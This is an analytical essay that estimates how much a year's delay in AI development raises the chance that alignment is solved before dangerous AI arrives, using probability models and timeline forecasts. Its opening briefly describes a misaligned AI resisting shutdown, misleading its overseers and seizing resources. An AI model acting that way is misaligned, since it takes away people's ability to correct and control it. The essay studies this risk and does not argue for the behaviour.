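# How uncertainty about alignment and capability arrival dates changes the value of a year's delay

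## Two uncertain dates and what one more year changes

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Researchers mainly worry that a very capable AI with the wrong goal may have reason to resist shutdown, mislead its overseers and gather resources, since power helps with almost any goal. The catastrophe at issue is the extreme case, where such behaviour spreads so far, and people fail so badly to correct it, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reserves the phrase "loss of control" for this case.

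One proposal is to slow AI development so that alignment research has more time to finish. A one-year delay may well add no safety. If researchers were going to have a working method five years before it was needed, they would have it six years before, and if they were going to be forty years late, they would still be thirty-nine years late. The delay changes the outcome only if the method would otherwise have arrived less than a year too late. Nobody knows whether that is the case, so the value of the delay has to be expressed as a probability.

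The alignment date is when a method good enough to make dangerously capable AI safe becomes available. The capability date is when AI capable of catastrophe without such a method first exists. The value of a year's delay is the rise, in percentage points, in the probability that alignment comes first if the capability date comes one year later. If the probability goes from 60% to 63%, the year was worth three points. This measure leaves out the harm of postponing whatever good advanced AI would do, including the deaths of people who will die waiting for cures it might have found.

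### The two-date model

In the simplest model, the outcome depends only on which comes first, the solution to alignment or the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). *Safety timelines*, a 2022 post from the research organisation Apart Research, describes this model. The model samples a date at random from a separate forecast for each event, repeats this many times, and counts how often the solution comes first. The post grew out of a meeting in London at which fourteen people drew their AGI timelines on a whiteboard. Very few of them had ever analysed when alignment would be solved. That omission matters because a forecast of AGI alone determines neither the chance of success nor the value of delay.

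The model crudely treats alignment as something that researchers either have or lack, whereas Carlsmith distinguishes several ways of avoiding loss of control. People might never build superintelligent agents, or they might build them but use them only for a few tasks, such as mathematics, or only in very restrictive conditions. Full success, in Carlsmith's sense, means building such agents and safely getting their main benefits. A model with one alignment date can't represent a method that halves the danger. It also doesn't distinguish between inventing a method and everyone using it. Carlsmith allows that one developer could solve the problem too late to matter, because a rogue AI is already loose or less careful developers hold more of the power.

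The alignment date might also pass without anyone being sure that it has. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* predicts that current plans will by default end in a "fairly ambiguous situation", in which developers must either gamble on deploying a superhuman system or find some way to block it. The two-date model would count a method that works but that nobody trusts as a success, though in practice it might change very little.

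Danger is unlikely to arrive on one day either. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* describes a more gradual process. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build and deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. The two-date model considers only the moment when the frontier reaches the level at which a failure would be catastrophic, and whether the safety range has reached that level by then. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that his version is also simplified, since real systems carry differing probabilities of disaster, with no sharp line between safe and unsafe, and a developer who could proceed safely may still choose not to. Other models, such as the one in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), replace the single deadline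 with a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, answers the same objection to a model with one launch day by arguing that the structure is easier to see with a discrete event and should carry over to messier cases. That seems to justify using two dates to find the direction of the effects, but less obviously their size. A number from the two-date model is best read as an estimate of how often timing would decide the outcome if nothing else affected it.

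### What the extra year adds

Let A be the alignment date and C the capability date. The gap between them, in years, is

D = C − A.

A positive gap D means that alignment comes first. If researchers find an alignment method in 2034 and the danger arrives in 2031, the gap is −3. Before any delay, the probability that alignment comes first is P(D > 0).

Now move the capability date back one year and leave the alignment date where it was. The new gap is D + 1. Alignment comes first if D + 1 > 0, which is the same as D > −1. Subtract the old probability from the new one:

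value of a year's delay = P(D > −1) − P(D > 0) = P(−1 < D ≤ 0).

A one-year delay changes the outcome only in histories where alignment would have been late by less than a year. Histories with a gap above zero were already safe, and those with a gap of −1 or lower still end badly.

By the same steps, a delay of h years is worth P(−h < D ≤ 0), which can never exceed P(D ≤ 0), the probability that alignment would have been late without the delay. When h is very small, the value is close to h multiplied by the density of D at zero (its probability per unit of time). If that density is 0.05 per year, a month's delay is worth about 0.4 percentage points. A full year is worth about five percentage points if the density stays roughly level between −1 and 0.

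Suppose the gap is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and +10 years. Without any delay, the chance of success is 50%. Each year of delay adds five percentage points, until success is certain after ten years.

Bringing the alignment date forward by a year has the same effect, since C − (A − 1) is also D + 1. In this model, the choice between a year of delay and a year saved in alignment research therefore depends only on cost and feasibility.

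The most questionable assumption is that a delay leaves the alignment date unchanged. Carlsmith attaches great importance to "automated alignment researchers", AI systems that would help to align their successors. If alignment research depends on such systems and the delay holds them up too, the alignment date slips with the capability date. If it slips by eight months for each year of delay, the gap widens by only four months and the year is worth P(−⅓ < D ≤ 0). If it slips by the full twelve, the year is worth nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which builds on Carlsmith's frontier and range, points out, however, that fast development shortens the time researchers have to work with systems of any given level, and that competition draws people and computing power away from safety. On that view, a slower pace makes each generation of systems more useful to alignment research, and the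 alignment date need not slip by much. The formula's assumption fits best when a delay stops only the most dangerous step and research on existing systems continues.

### Overlap, and a ceiling on the value of delay

The two dates are probably not independent, but nothing so far required them to be. A reader of *Safety timelines* objected that it draws the dates separately, and the reply accepted that the calculation was only an illustration. Correlation between the dates changes how widely D is spread, but the value of a year is still P(−1 < D ≤ 0).

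Independence does, however, allow a simple formula in terms of the two original forecasts. Write a(t) for the density of the alignment date and c(t) for the density of the capability date. The probability that danger arrives in a short interval dt around time t is c(t)dt. Given that it does, the probability that alignment arrives within the next h years, for small h, is about a(t)h. A delay of h rescues exactly these histories. Multiply the two, add up over all t and divide by h, and the result is the density of the gap at zero:

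density of D at zero = ∫ a(t) c(t) dt.

This integral measures the overlap of the forecasts, or how much of their probability falls on the same dates. A period contributes nothing if either alignment or danger could not arrive then, however likely the other is.

A ceiling follows in one line. Let a* be the highest value that a(t) ever takes. Replacing a(t) by a* can only make the integral larger, and c(t) integrates to one, so

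∫ a(t) c(t) dt ≤ a* ∫ c(t) dt = a*.

Swapping the roles of the two dates gives the same bound with the peak of c(t), so the overlap is no greater than the lower of the two peaks. By the same argument, a year's delay cannot be worth more than the probability of the most likely twelve months in either forecast.

If someone thinks the two dates are independent and gives no twelve-month period more than a 4% chance of containing the alignment date, they cannot consistently value a year's delay at more than four percentage points, however sure they are about when dangerous AI will come. Knowing the capability date precisely helps them reach that ceiling only if the date falls at the peak of their alignment forecast.

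It matters here whether the two dates are independent. If a working alignment method were certain to appear six months after dangerous AI, whenever that arrived, D would always be −0.5. A year's delay would then be worth a hundred points, even if nobody could predict either date to within fifty years. Anyone who claims that a short delay is very valuable needs to explain what ties the dates together and keeps alignment a little behind.

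The integral is easy to check with two exponential forecasts. Suppose that alignment arrives at a constant rate of 0.05 per year, for an average wait of twenty years, and dangerous AI at a rate of 0.2, for an average wait of five. The probability that alignment comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, or 20%. (This is a standard result; *Unit Shiha Distribution and its Applications to Engineering and Medical Data* (2026) gives it as a failure probability.) The overlap integral is 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.25, or four percentage points per year. A direct calculation gives nearly the same answer. A year's head start gives alignment a 4.9% chance of arriving during that year, but one time in five it would have come first anyway, so the gain is 3.9 points.

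### The same problem in engineering

Engineers have long used this mathematics, which they call the stress-strength model. A part with strength Y survives a stress X if Y is greater than X. O'Reilly's *Load–Strength Interference*, a chapter from a reliability textbook, gives everyday examples such as a shaft that fractures when the torque exceeds its strength. *The stress-strength model and its generalizations* (Kotz, Lumelʹskiĭ and Pensky, 2003) is a monograph on the subject, and many papers have the expression P(X < Y) in their titles.

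Here, the capability date corresponds to strength and the alignment date to stress, because researchers have until dangerous AI arrives to solve alignment, and the alignment date determines how much time they need. Survival means that they need less time than they have. A year's delay adds one year to the strength.

Auburn University's *Interference Theory for Stress and Strength* includes an example in which the more uncertain of two quantities largely determines the result. A component's strength averages 100 megapascals and usually falls within 10 of that. The stress on it averages 50 but follows an exponential distribution, so it varies much more. The component survives with probability 0.862. Fixing the strength at exactly 100 raises that only to 0.865, while fixing the stress at 50 raises it to 0.9999997. Likewise, a better forecast of a date that people already know fairly well does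 little, so years of work on sharper AGI timelines may barely change the estimated value of delay if the alignment date remains a guess.

The area that lies under both forecast curves does not measure the value of delay. Neal, Matthews and Vangel, in *Uncertainties in Obtaining High Reliability from Stress-Strength Models*, likewise warn engineers that the area shared by two curves is not the probability of failure. Two identical bell curves share all of their area, however wide they are. Yet a short delay is worth 14 points per year if each curve has a standard deviation of two years, and only 2.8 if each has a standard deviation of ten, because wider curves put less probability on any one date.

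### When more uncertainty helps and when it hurts

Bell curves, or normal distributions, show the effect of uncertainty most clearly. If both dates are normal and independent, the gap is normal as well. Its mean m is the mean capability date minus the mean alignment date. Its spread s, measured as a standard deviation, combines the spreads of the two forecasts in the way that Auburn University gives for stress and strength:

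s² = s_A² + s_C².

Spreads of 12 and 5 years, for example, combine to 13. (If the dates have a correlation ρ and are jointly normal, subtract 2ρs_A s_C from the right-hand side; dates that move together make the gap narrower.) The density of the gap at zero is then

exp(−m²/2s²) / (s√(2π)).

The spread, s, appears twice, with opposite effects. Dividing by s lowers the whole curve, because the same probability has to cover more years. The exponential term rises with s, because a wider curve reaches further from its centre and puts more of its probability near zero. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to s is (m² − s²)/s³. It is positive while s is smaller than |m|, where the exponential term has the larger effect, and negative once s is larger.

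More uncertainty raises the value of delay when the spread is smaller than the expected gap, and lowers it when the spread is larger. The value peaks when the two are equal, at about 0.24/|m|, where m is the expected gap in years. If alignment and danger are on average five years apart, in either order, the value is at most 4.8 percentage points per year, however uncertain the dates are. At fifteen years apart, the maximum is 1.6.

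The table gives the density at zero in percentage points per year of delay.

| Mean gap m (years) | s = 2 | s = 5 | s = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 15 | about 10⁻¹¹ | 0.09 | 1.6 |

When the mean gap is zero, these values halve each time the spread doubles. When it is five or fifteen years, they start near zero at small spreads, rise to a single peak where s equals |m|, and then fall slowly, approaching the values for a mean gap of zero.

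Few people can place the alignment date to within a few years, so the right-hand column, where the spread is fifteen years, is worth particular attention. At that spread, another year is worth about the same whether the mean gap is zero or five years, and a mean gap of fifteen lowers its value only from 2.7 points to 1.6. Much of the argument about delay is over which date comes first on average. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that one researcher left a safety job believing that current strategies will be enough, but the article says some of the biggest problems remain far from solved. For someone with a wide enough forecast, settling this dispute would greatly change the chance of survival but only modestly change the value of one more year.

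The probability that alignment comes first and the value of a year's delay are different quantities. The odds are even throughout the top row of the table, but the value of delay falls from nearly 20 points to fewer than three. With a mean gap of five years and a spread of five, alignment comes first with a probability of 84%, or 16% if the mean gap is −5. In either case, delay is worth nearly twice as much as at even odds with a spread of fifteen. Delay has a high value when either date could plausibly come first by a small margin, and even odds are not enough if the margin is likely to be decades in either direction.

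The density at zero is the same for mean gaps of +5 and −5, but the sign affects the value of a full year's delay. Delay makes up for gaps just below zero. When people expect alignment to be late, those gaps are nearer the centre of the bell curve, and the density rises as the delay lengthens. With a spread of two years and a mean gap of −5, the first year is worth only 1.7 points, while the fifth is worth 19. With a mean gap of +5, the first year is worth 0.5 points and later years even less. Someone who is fairly sure that alignment will be a few years late therefore has reason to think a one-year pause nearly pointless and a five-year pause extremely valuable.

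Bostrom finds a related pattern in a model where the risk declines steadily as safety work goes on. The longest delays before launch make sense when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. Very fast progress makes a long delay unnecessary, and very slow progress means that waiting achieves too little. Bostrom's recommended delays do not transfer, because he counts the life expectancy of people now alive, including those who would die waiting. But the underlying reason still applies: a delay is worthwhile when the extra time is likely to make a difference before it runs out.

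The numbers in the middle of the table are reasonably trustworthy, but the entry in the bottom left is fragile. Neal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested the stress-strength model by mixing a small share of more scattered values into a bell curve. A 5% admixture made no difference when the true reliability was 95%, but a 1% admixture, almost invisible on a graph, raised a predicted failure rate of one in a million to 1,011 in a million. The bottom-left entry assumes with certainty that a gap averaging fifteen years has a spread of only two years. A 1% chance that the spread is really fifteen years would raise the value of delay to about 0.016 points per year, which is still tiny but more than a billion times the figure in the table.

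Alignment will be solved at most once, so we can't learn about the tails of its date distribution through repeated tests, as an engineer can by breaking more specimens. A bell curve for that date is a convenient assumption. Other forecasts with the same median can give a different value for the same year of delay. Examples are a heavy-tailed forecast, in which very late dates stay plausible, and a log-uniform one, which makes 1 to 10 years as likely as 10 to 100.

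## A 2022 estimate worked through, then repeated with 2026 dates

The combined AGI forecasts that people drew at the London meeting behind *Safety timelines* were close to the forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The few who also offered a date for solving alignment had timelines that ended in 2037, then fifteen years away. Apart Research centred its alignment forecast on that year, using a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ten years.

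The curve is only an illustration, as Apart Research said in a footnote. The 2037 date came from a few people's guesses. The curve also implies a 7% chance that researchers had solved alignment before the meeting began, which everyone there knew was false. One reader suggested replacing the guess with records of how long similar research had taken, such as old government grants. Apart Research replied that it was already looking at how long mathematical problems take to solve. The estimate is still useful as a worked example because it puts explicit numbers on both dates and anyone can redo the calculation.

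When Apart Research sampled dates from the alignment curve and from a Metaculus forecast for AGI, alignment came first 58.73% of the time.

### Which capability forecast fits

Suppose the capability forecast was also a normal curve with a ten-year spread. The gap between the two arrival dates then has a spread of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1 years. For alignment to come first 58.73% of the time, the average gap must be 3.1 years, which puts the capability median in early 2040.

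The formula in *Safety timelines* refers to the Metaculus question on "weak" AGI, which set easier tests than Metaculus's other AGI question at the time. Hadshar, who wrote up a forecasting tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the medians on 31 October 2022 as 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for the stronger version. The published answer fits the 2040 median, so the label in the formula is probably a mistake. With a median of 2028 and the same spreads, alignment would have come first only 26% of the time.

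The actual Metaculus forecast was not shaped much like a bell curve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed AI timelines, recorded it on 11 October 2022. The 314 forecasters gave general AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, 29% by 2030, 63% by 2050, 83% by 2100 and 90% by 2193, with a median of 2039. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates and comparing the result with the 2037 alignment curve gives a 59% chance that alignment comes first, which supports the published figure.

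### What a year was worth in 2022

In this estimate, a year's delay is worth at most 4.0 percentage points under any capability forecast, because no twelve-month period contains more than 4.0% of the alignment curve's probability. With a normally distributed capability forecast centred on 2040, the delay is worth 2.7 points.

With the real Metaculus forecast, a year's delay is worth only about 1.9. Both versions give alignment a 59% chance of coming first, but the value of a year differs by almost a third between them. Most of the difference comes from the forecast's long tail. Metaculus forecasters put 37% of their probability after 2050, by which time the alignment curve gives a 90% chance that alignment is ready. If AGI comes that late, alignment is almost certainly ready, and an extra year makes almost no difference. Another tenth of the forecast fell before 2025, when alignment had little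 chance of being ready even with an extra year. That left about half the probability on dates when a year could matter much.

Other forecasts from the same period give a similar picture. Epoch AI's review also covers forecasts by Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records, and by Ajeya Cotra, whose well-known model of AI timelines is based on the computation that brains and evolution use. It includes an AI Impacts survey of 738 machine-learning researchers as well. The review's most sceptical inputs include Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which estimate the chance of transformative AI mainly from how long and how hard people have tried without success. The table compares each forecast with the same alignment curve, again with probability spread evenly between the published dates.

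| Capability forecast | Median | Alignment comes first | Value of a year's delay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2040 | 64% | 2.0 |
| Metaculus | 2039 | 59% | 1.9 |
| Samotsvety | 2043 | 62% | 1.7 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2059 | 78% | 1.3 |
| Davidson | after 2100 | 93% | 0.3 |

Someone who shared Davidson's numbers had little reason to want a delay, since alignment would probably be solved decades before it was needed. For the others, a year's delay was worth between one and two points.

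These figures treat a missed alignment date as a catastrophe, but Apart Research did not. It collected 24 researchers' estimates of the chance that AGI would end in disaster, which averaged 28.73%, and gave an alignment solution a 90% chance of working. A year's delay would then cut the risk by at most 0.2873 × 0.9 × 4.0, or about one percentage point. That is probably too low because, as Apart Research acknowledged in another footnote, many of the estimates already allowed for safety research. Scaling them down again for the chance of a solution counts that research twice. The average was also unreliable. One of the researchers replied that the 30% in the list came from a much more specific scenario, and that the figure for the intended case should be about 10%.

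### A much gloomier forecast from the same year

Metaculus also asked directly whether anyone would solve the control problem before the first AGI. A solution could be alignment or another approach, such as restricting what an AI can do. *AI safety and timelines*, an essay entered in a contest on the site, reports that Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 10% in April 2022. Their median date for AGI at that time was 2037, the same year the London group had suggested for alignment.

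If the alignment and capability forecasts had the same median, alignment would have an even chance of coming first. The Metaculus forecasters gave it a 10% chance, so they must have expected alignment much later than capability. If both forecasts have a spread of ten years, a 10% chance implies a median of about 2055 for alignment. A year's delay would then raise that chance by 1.3 percentage points, roughly half the 2.7 points in the version with a 2040 alignment median.

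Part of the disagreement may come from the wording. The question resolves negatively if someone solves the problem after AGI but before superintelligence, even though that might be soon enough. But forecasters expected that window to be short, with a median of about six months, so it can't explain a difference between 59% and 10%. The question also counts other control methods, but that should have pushed the answer up, so it can't explain the difference either. The people who answered were more pessimistic about alignment research than the few who drew dates in London, though both groups had little evidence.

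### How far the capability forecast has moved

The capability arrival dates in the 2022 estimate are now badly outdated. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has revised its forecasts several times in a year, moving them both earlier and later. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

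That milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. After the December model, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026, their medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), coding agents had improved faster than the group expected, and the length of the tasks they could handle was doubling more quickly.

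In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made only small changes to their medians, but they published ranges that show how differently three colleagues can see the same evidence. Each range runs from the date by which the forecaster gives the automated coder a 10% chance to the date by which the chance is 90%:

- Kokotajlo: January 2027 to April 2030, with a median of November 2027.
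- Halstead: January 2027 to January 2050, with a median of January 2029.
- Lifland: June 2027 to October 2070, with a median of January 2030.

The early ends of these ranges are within six months of each other, but the late ends are forty years apart. The AI Futures Project had explained to a reader of its earlier model that forecasts tend to narrow when they move earlier and widen when they move later. Later forecasts are less certain because growth in computing power and research staff slows further into the future, which stretches the right-hand tail.

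The largest revision came in November, after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. All the forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, will probably arrive during 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

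These forecasts suit this calculation because they assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and the model's input is the date the capability would arrive without a delay.

Metaculus forecasts have also moved earlier, though by less. In a 2026 listing, the median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, eight or nine years earlier than in October 2022. Over the same period, the middle half of the forecast narrowed from between about 2029 and about 2080 to between March 2028 and October 2036.

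### The case for staying uncertain

The philosopher Toby Ord argued earlier in 2026 that nearly everyone's forecast should be wide. Well-informed people disagree about AI timelines by decades. A narrow forecast assigns very little probability to the other side being closer to the truth, and Ord points out that between equals this happens half the time. Even people known for short timelines gave wide ranges when Ord was writing. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. His forecast is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of technological progress, which is close to the definition of the capability date.

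The record since then counts against the later dates in such a range. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly expected too much, and only slightly. This is a good reason to move a forecast earlier but a weaker reason to narrow it, since the same errors show how far off forecasts can be.

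Researchers still disagree about arrival dates. At the end of November, Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### The sum with 2026 dates

For a simple version of the new calculation, we can keep the 2037 alignment curve, assume that alignment is still unsolved at the start of 2027, and set the capability date at the start of 2028. This treats the AI Futures Project's view as certain, which it isn't, but we can add wider forecasts afterwards.

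The assumption that alignment is unsolved removes everything before 2027 from the curve. This is 15.9% of its probability, and the remaining 84.1% has to be scaled up to make a whole. The original curve put 2.5% on the year 2027, so

chance that alignment comes first = 0.0254 / 0.841 = 3.0%.

A year's delay adds the probability of a solution during 2028, which was 2.8% on the original curve:

value of a year's delay = 0.0278 / 0.841 = 3.3 percentage points.

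In the version with a 2040 median, the chance of success was 59% and the value of a year's delay was 2.7 points. The chance of success has fallen to about a twentieth of that, but the value of a year's delay has risen slightly. Making the changes one at a time helps explain why.

| Assumption | Alignment comes first | Value of a year's delay (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability median of 2040, ten-year spread | 59% | 2.7 |
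| Capability date certain to be the start of 2040 | 62% | 3.8 |
| Capability date certain to be the start of 2028 | 18% | 2.8 |
| The same, with alignment unsolved at the start of 2027 | 3% | 3.3 |

Narrowing the capability forecast at first raises the value of a year's delay, because 2040 is close to the peak of the alignment curve and the wide forecast put much of its probability on dates when a delay is worth less. Moving the forecast twelve years earlier then removes most of that gain. Finally, knowing that nobody solved alignment before 2027 rules out the cases in which it was solved well before it was needed. This greatly lowers the chance of success, but it makes alignment slightly more likely to be solved in each remaining year on the curve.

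The chance of success is the area under the alignment curve to the left of the capability date, and the value of a short delay is the height of the curve at that date. Moving the capability date from 2040 to 2028 cuts off most of that area. The height changes much less, because a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years is still at two-thirds of its peak height nine years from its centre.

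Narrowing a capability forecast raises the value of a year's delay if the forecast date is near the peak of the alignment curve, but can lower it nearly to zero if the date is far out in the tail. The effect is small around 2028. On the original curve, with a capability median of 2028, a year's delay is worth 2.4 points if the forecast has a ten-year spread and 2.8 if the date is certain.

### A different spread for the alignment date

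Nobody derived the ten-year spread from evidence, so the result should be checked against other spreads. This table keeps the alignment curve centred on 2037 and the capability date at the start of 2028, and again assumes that alignment is unsolved at the start of 2027. The last three columns give the total points that a delay adds.

| Standard deviation of alignment date | Alignment comes first without delay | One year's delay | Five years' delay | Ten years' delay |
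|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.3% | 1.9 | 18 | 56 |
| 10 years | 3.0% | 3.3 | 19 | 42 |
| 20 years | 2.6% | 2.6 | 14 | 28 |

Both changes lower the value of the first year of delay. A short delay is worth most when the spread roughly matches the expected gap. The gap here is nine years, so a ten-year spread puts the value near its maximum.

The spread affects longer delays differently. A ten-year delay is worth twice as much with a five-year spread as with a twenty-year spread, because it moves the capability date past most of the narrower curve. Later years again add more than the first, but only modestly with a ten-year spread, where the first year adds 3.3 points and the fifth adds 4.3.

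### Wider capability forecasts

The earlier calculation treated the capability date as certain only for convenience. The next table uses forecasts made in 2026 instead and keeps the ten-year alignment curve. Forecasters published only a few points on each curve, so the tails are approximate, and the values could be off by a few tenths of a point. The three August forecasts are for the automated coder, which may arrive somewhat before AI that could cause a catastrophe. The table includes them mainly because their widths differ so much.

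| Capability forecast | Median | Alignment comes first | Value of a year's delay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | January 2028 | 3% | 3.3 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | November 2027 | 5% | 3.3 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | January 2029 | 25% | 3.2 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | January 2030 | 35% | 3.0 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | November 2030 | 30% | 3.3 |
| Ord | 2038 | 55% | 2.5 |

The chance of success varies by a factor of almost twenty, but the value of a year's delay varies by only about a third. Someone who switched from Ord's forecast to Kokotajlo's would think alignment much less likely to come first, but would have only slightly more reason to want a year's delay.

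This happens because the wide forecasts spread their probability over both the 2030s, where the alignment curve is highest, and the second half of the century, where delay does nothing. The two effects roughly cancel. Whether timelines are short or long therefore affects the value of a single year's delay less than participants in that debate might expect, but it greatly affects how soon anyone would have to arrange the delay. If the date is 2028, a pause has to begin within about a year, whereas on Ord's forecast there is a good chance that people will have another decade to prepare.

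### The alignment date is the weaker half

All the 2026 figures still depend on an alignment date that a few people drew on a whiteboard four years ago. If the alignment median moves from 2037 to 2047, while the ten-year spread and the 2028 capability date stay the same, alignment comes first only 0.6% of the time and a year's delay is worth 0.7 points. If the median moves to 2032 instead, the figures are 5.2% and 5.4 points. This fifteen-year difference in the alignment median changes the value of a year's delay by a factor of seven, far more than any disagreement about capability in the table above.

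Recent opinion gives some reason to favour the later dates. The 2026 post *how hard a problem is alignment my opinionated answer* considers whether the work will be finished in time and concludes "Very likely not". In their November update, Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Both judgements are consistent with a 3% chance of success and with a 0.6% chance, but a year's delay is worth more than four times as much in the first case. The forecaster therefore has to estimate how late alignment will be, not only whether it will be late.

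Alignment could also arrive earlier. If AI has roughly doubled the speed of capabilities research, it may do something similar for alignment research. Suppose that from the start of 2027 alignment researchers do two years of work in every calendar year. By the start of 2028 they have done the work that the original curve assigns to 2027 and 2028, and alignment comes first 6.3% of the time. A year's delay then gives them the equivalent of 2029 and 2030, and its value rises from 3.3 points to 7.4. This holds only if researchers keep the use of their AI systems during the delay. Without those systems they would return to their old speed, and the extra year would be worth only about half as much.

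## When nobody knows the difficulty to within a factor of ten

A bell curve centred on 2037 with a ten-year spread implies confidence about how hard alignment is. If the work began in 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, the curve gives a probability of more than 99% that alignment takes between 10 and 100 years in total. Few researchers would say they know that much. A chart by Chris Olah of Anthropic shows a range of difficulty from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P vs NP (an open problem in computer science) to "impossible". Informed people disagree about where alignment belongs on it.

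*How hard a problem is alignment* puts rough numbers on the chart. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and the rocketry that led to the Moon landings took about three and a half million. Alignment research has used between 3,600 and 27,000 so far. These estimates come from language models, which disagreed with each other severalfold, but the figures for the steam engine and Apollo are more than a hundredfold apart. Someone who can't say which of the two alignment is closer to doesn't know its difficulty to within a factor of ten.

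### Cotton-Barratt's models

In 2014 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed simple models for problems like this, such as building an economical fusion reactor or proving the Goldbach conjecture. People solve each problem completely once their effort reaches a threshold, and not at all before then. Nobody knows even roughly where the threshold is. As a test of this ignorance, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30% chance of containing the threshold.

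A forecast that passes the test has to be wide when plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten takes up the same distance. It will probably also be smooth, unless the forecaster has specific ideas about how the solution will come. Cotton-Barratt therefore replaces the curve with a flat box that runs from x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to y, the most. This is a log-uniform distribution. The chance of success by the time people have spent effort z is

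ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Every doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of solving the problem, so the expected benefit grows with the logarithm of effort, although the actual benefit arrives all at once. The chance that one more unit of effort solves the problem is 1/(z ln(y/x)), which halves each time the total effort, z, doubles.

Logarithmic returns can also arise when alignment is many problems instead of one. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt considers a field of unrelated problems whose difficulties spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude. If each tenfold band of difficulty contains about as many problems as the last, each band takes ten times as much effort to clear as the one before and yields roughly the same benefit. The pattern weakens when few problems remain. With 100 problems worked on in parallel, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal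 return by a factor of only 1.4, where the logarithmic rule predicts 2. With 200 problems over a wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9. But if safety requires solving every problem, the hardest one sets the alignment date and the single threshold is the better model.

### From effort to years

If research effort stays constant, we can measure it in years. Suppose that alignment takes between 1 and 1,000 years of work, with a log-uniform forecast. (This gives each factor of ten a third of the probability, slightly more than Cotton-Barratt's test allows.) If dangerous AI arrives at the end of year t, a year's delay is worth

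ln((t + 1)/t) / ln 1,000.

Going from year 5 to year 6 adds 2.6 percentage points, and going from year 50 to year 51 adds 0.3.

These values come from a forecast made before any work began. If researchers would recognise a solution and haven't found one, the forecast has to change. Cotton-Barratt's update rules out the difficulty levels they have already passed and scales up the probability of the rest. After t years of failure, the value of another year becomes ln((t + 1)/t) / ln(1,000/t). This is higher than under the original forecast because the probability is now spread over a narrower range.

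| Years needed | Year 5 to 6 (points) | Year 50 to 51 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| The same, given no solution so far | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| The same, given no solution so far | 1.5 | 0.2 |

Raising the upper limit from a thousand years to a million halves the original values, because it doubles the width of the range on a logarithmic scale. The values after the update fall by somewhat more than half.

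### What a quarter-century without a solution implies

Cotton-Barratt's other model for a problem of unknown difficulty is the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and a tail that falls as a power of the effort required. After effort z without success, the chance that one more unit solves the problem is α/z, so, as with the box, it is inversely proportional to the work already done. A smaller α means a thicker tail.

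*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) derives the same distribution from a more concrete kind of uncertainty. Applied to alignment, the argument assumes that researchers have a constant but unknown chance of success each year, with every rate from zero up to some maximum equally likely at first. If the true rate were high, researchers would probably have succeeded by now, so each year of failure shifts belief towards the lower rates. The chance of still having no solution eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, which is a Pareto tail with α = 1. The expected wait gets longer even though the problem has not become harder. After 26 years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is about 4%, and the median remaining wait is 26 years.

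With 2026 dates, both models can take the place of the 2037 bell curve in the earlier calculation. The next table counts work from the start of 2001, assumes that alignment is still unsolved at the start of 2027, and again sets the capability date at the start of 2028. The last three columns show how many points a delay adds in total.

| Alignment forecast | Alignment comes first without delay | One year's delay | Five years' delay | Ten years' delay |
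|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve centred on 2037 | 3.0% | 3.3 | 19 | 42 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 3.7% | 3.4 | 15 | 26 |
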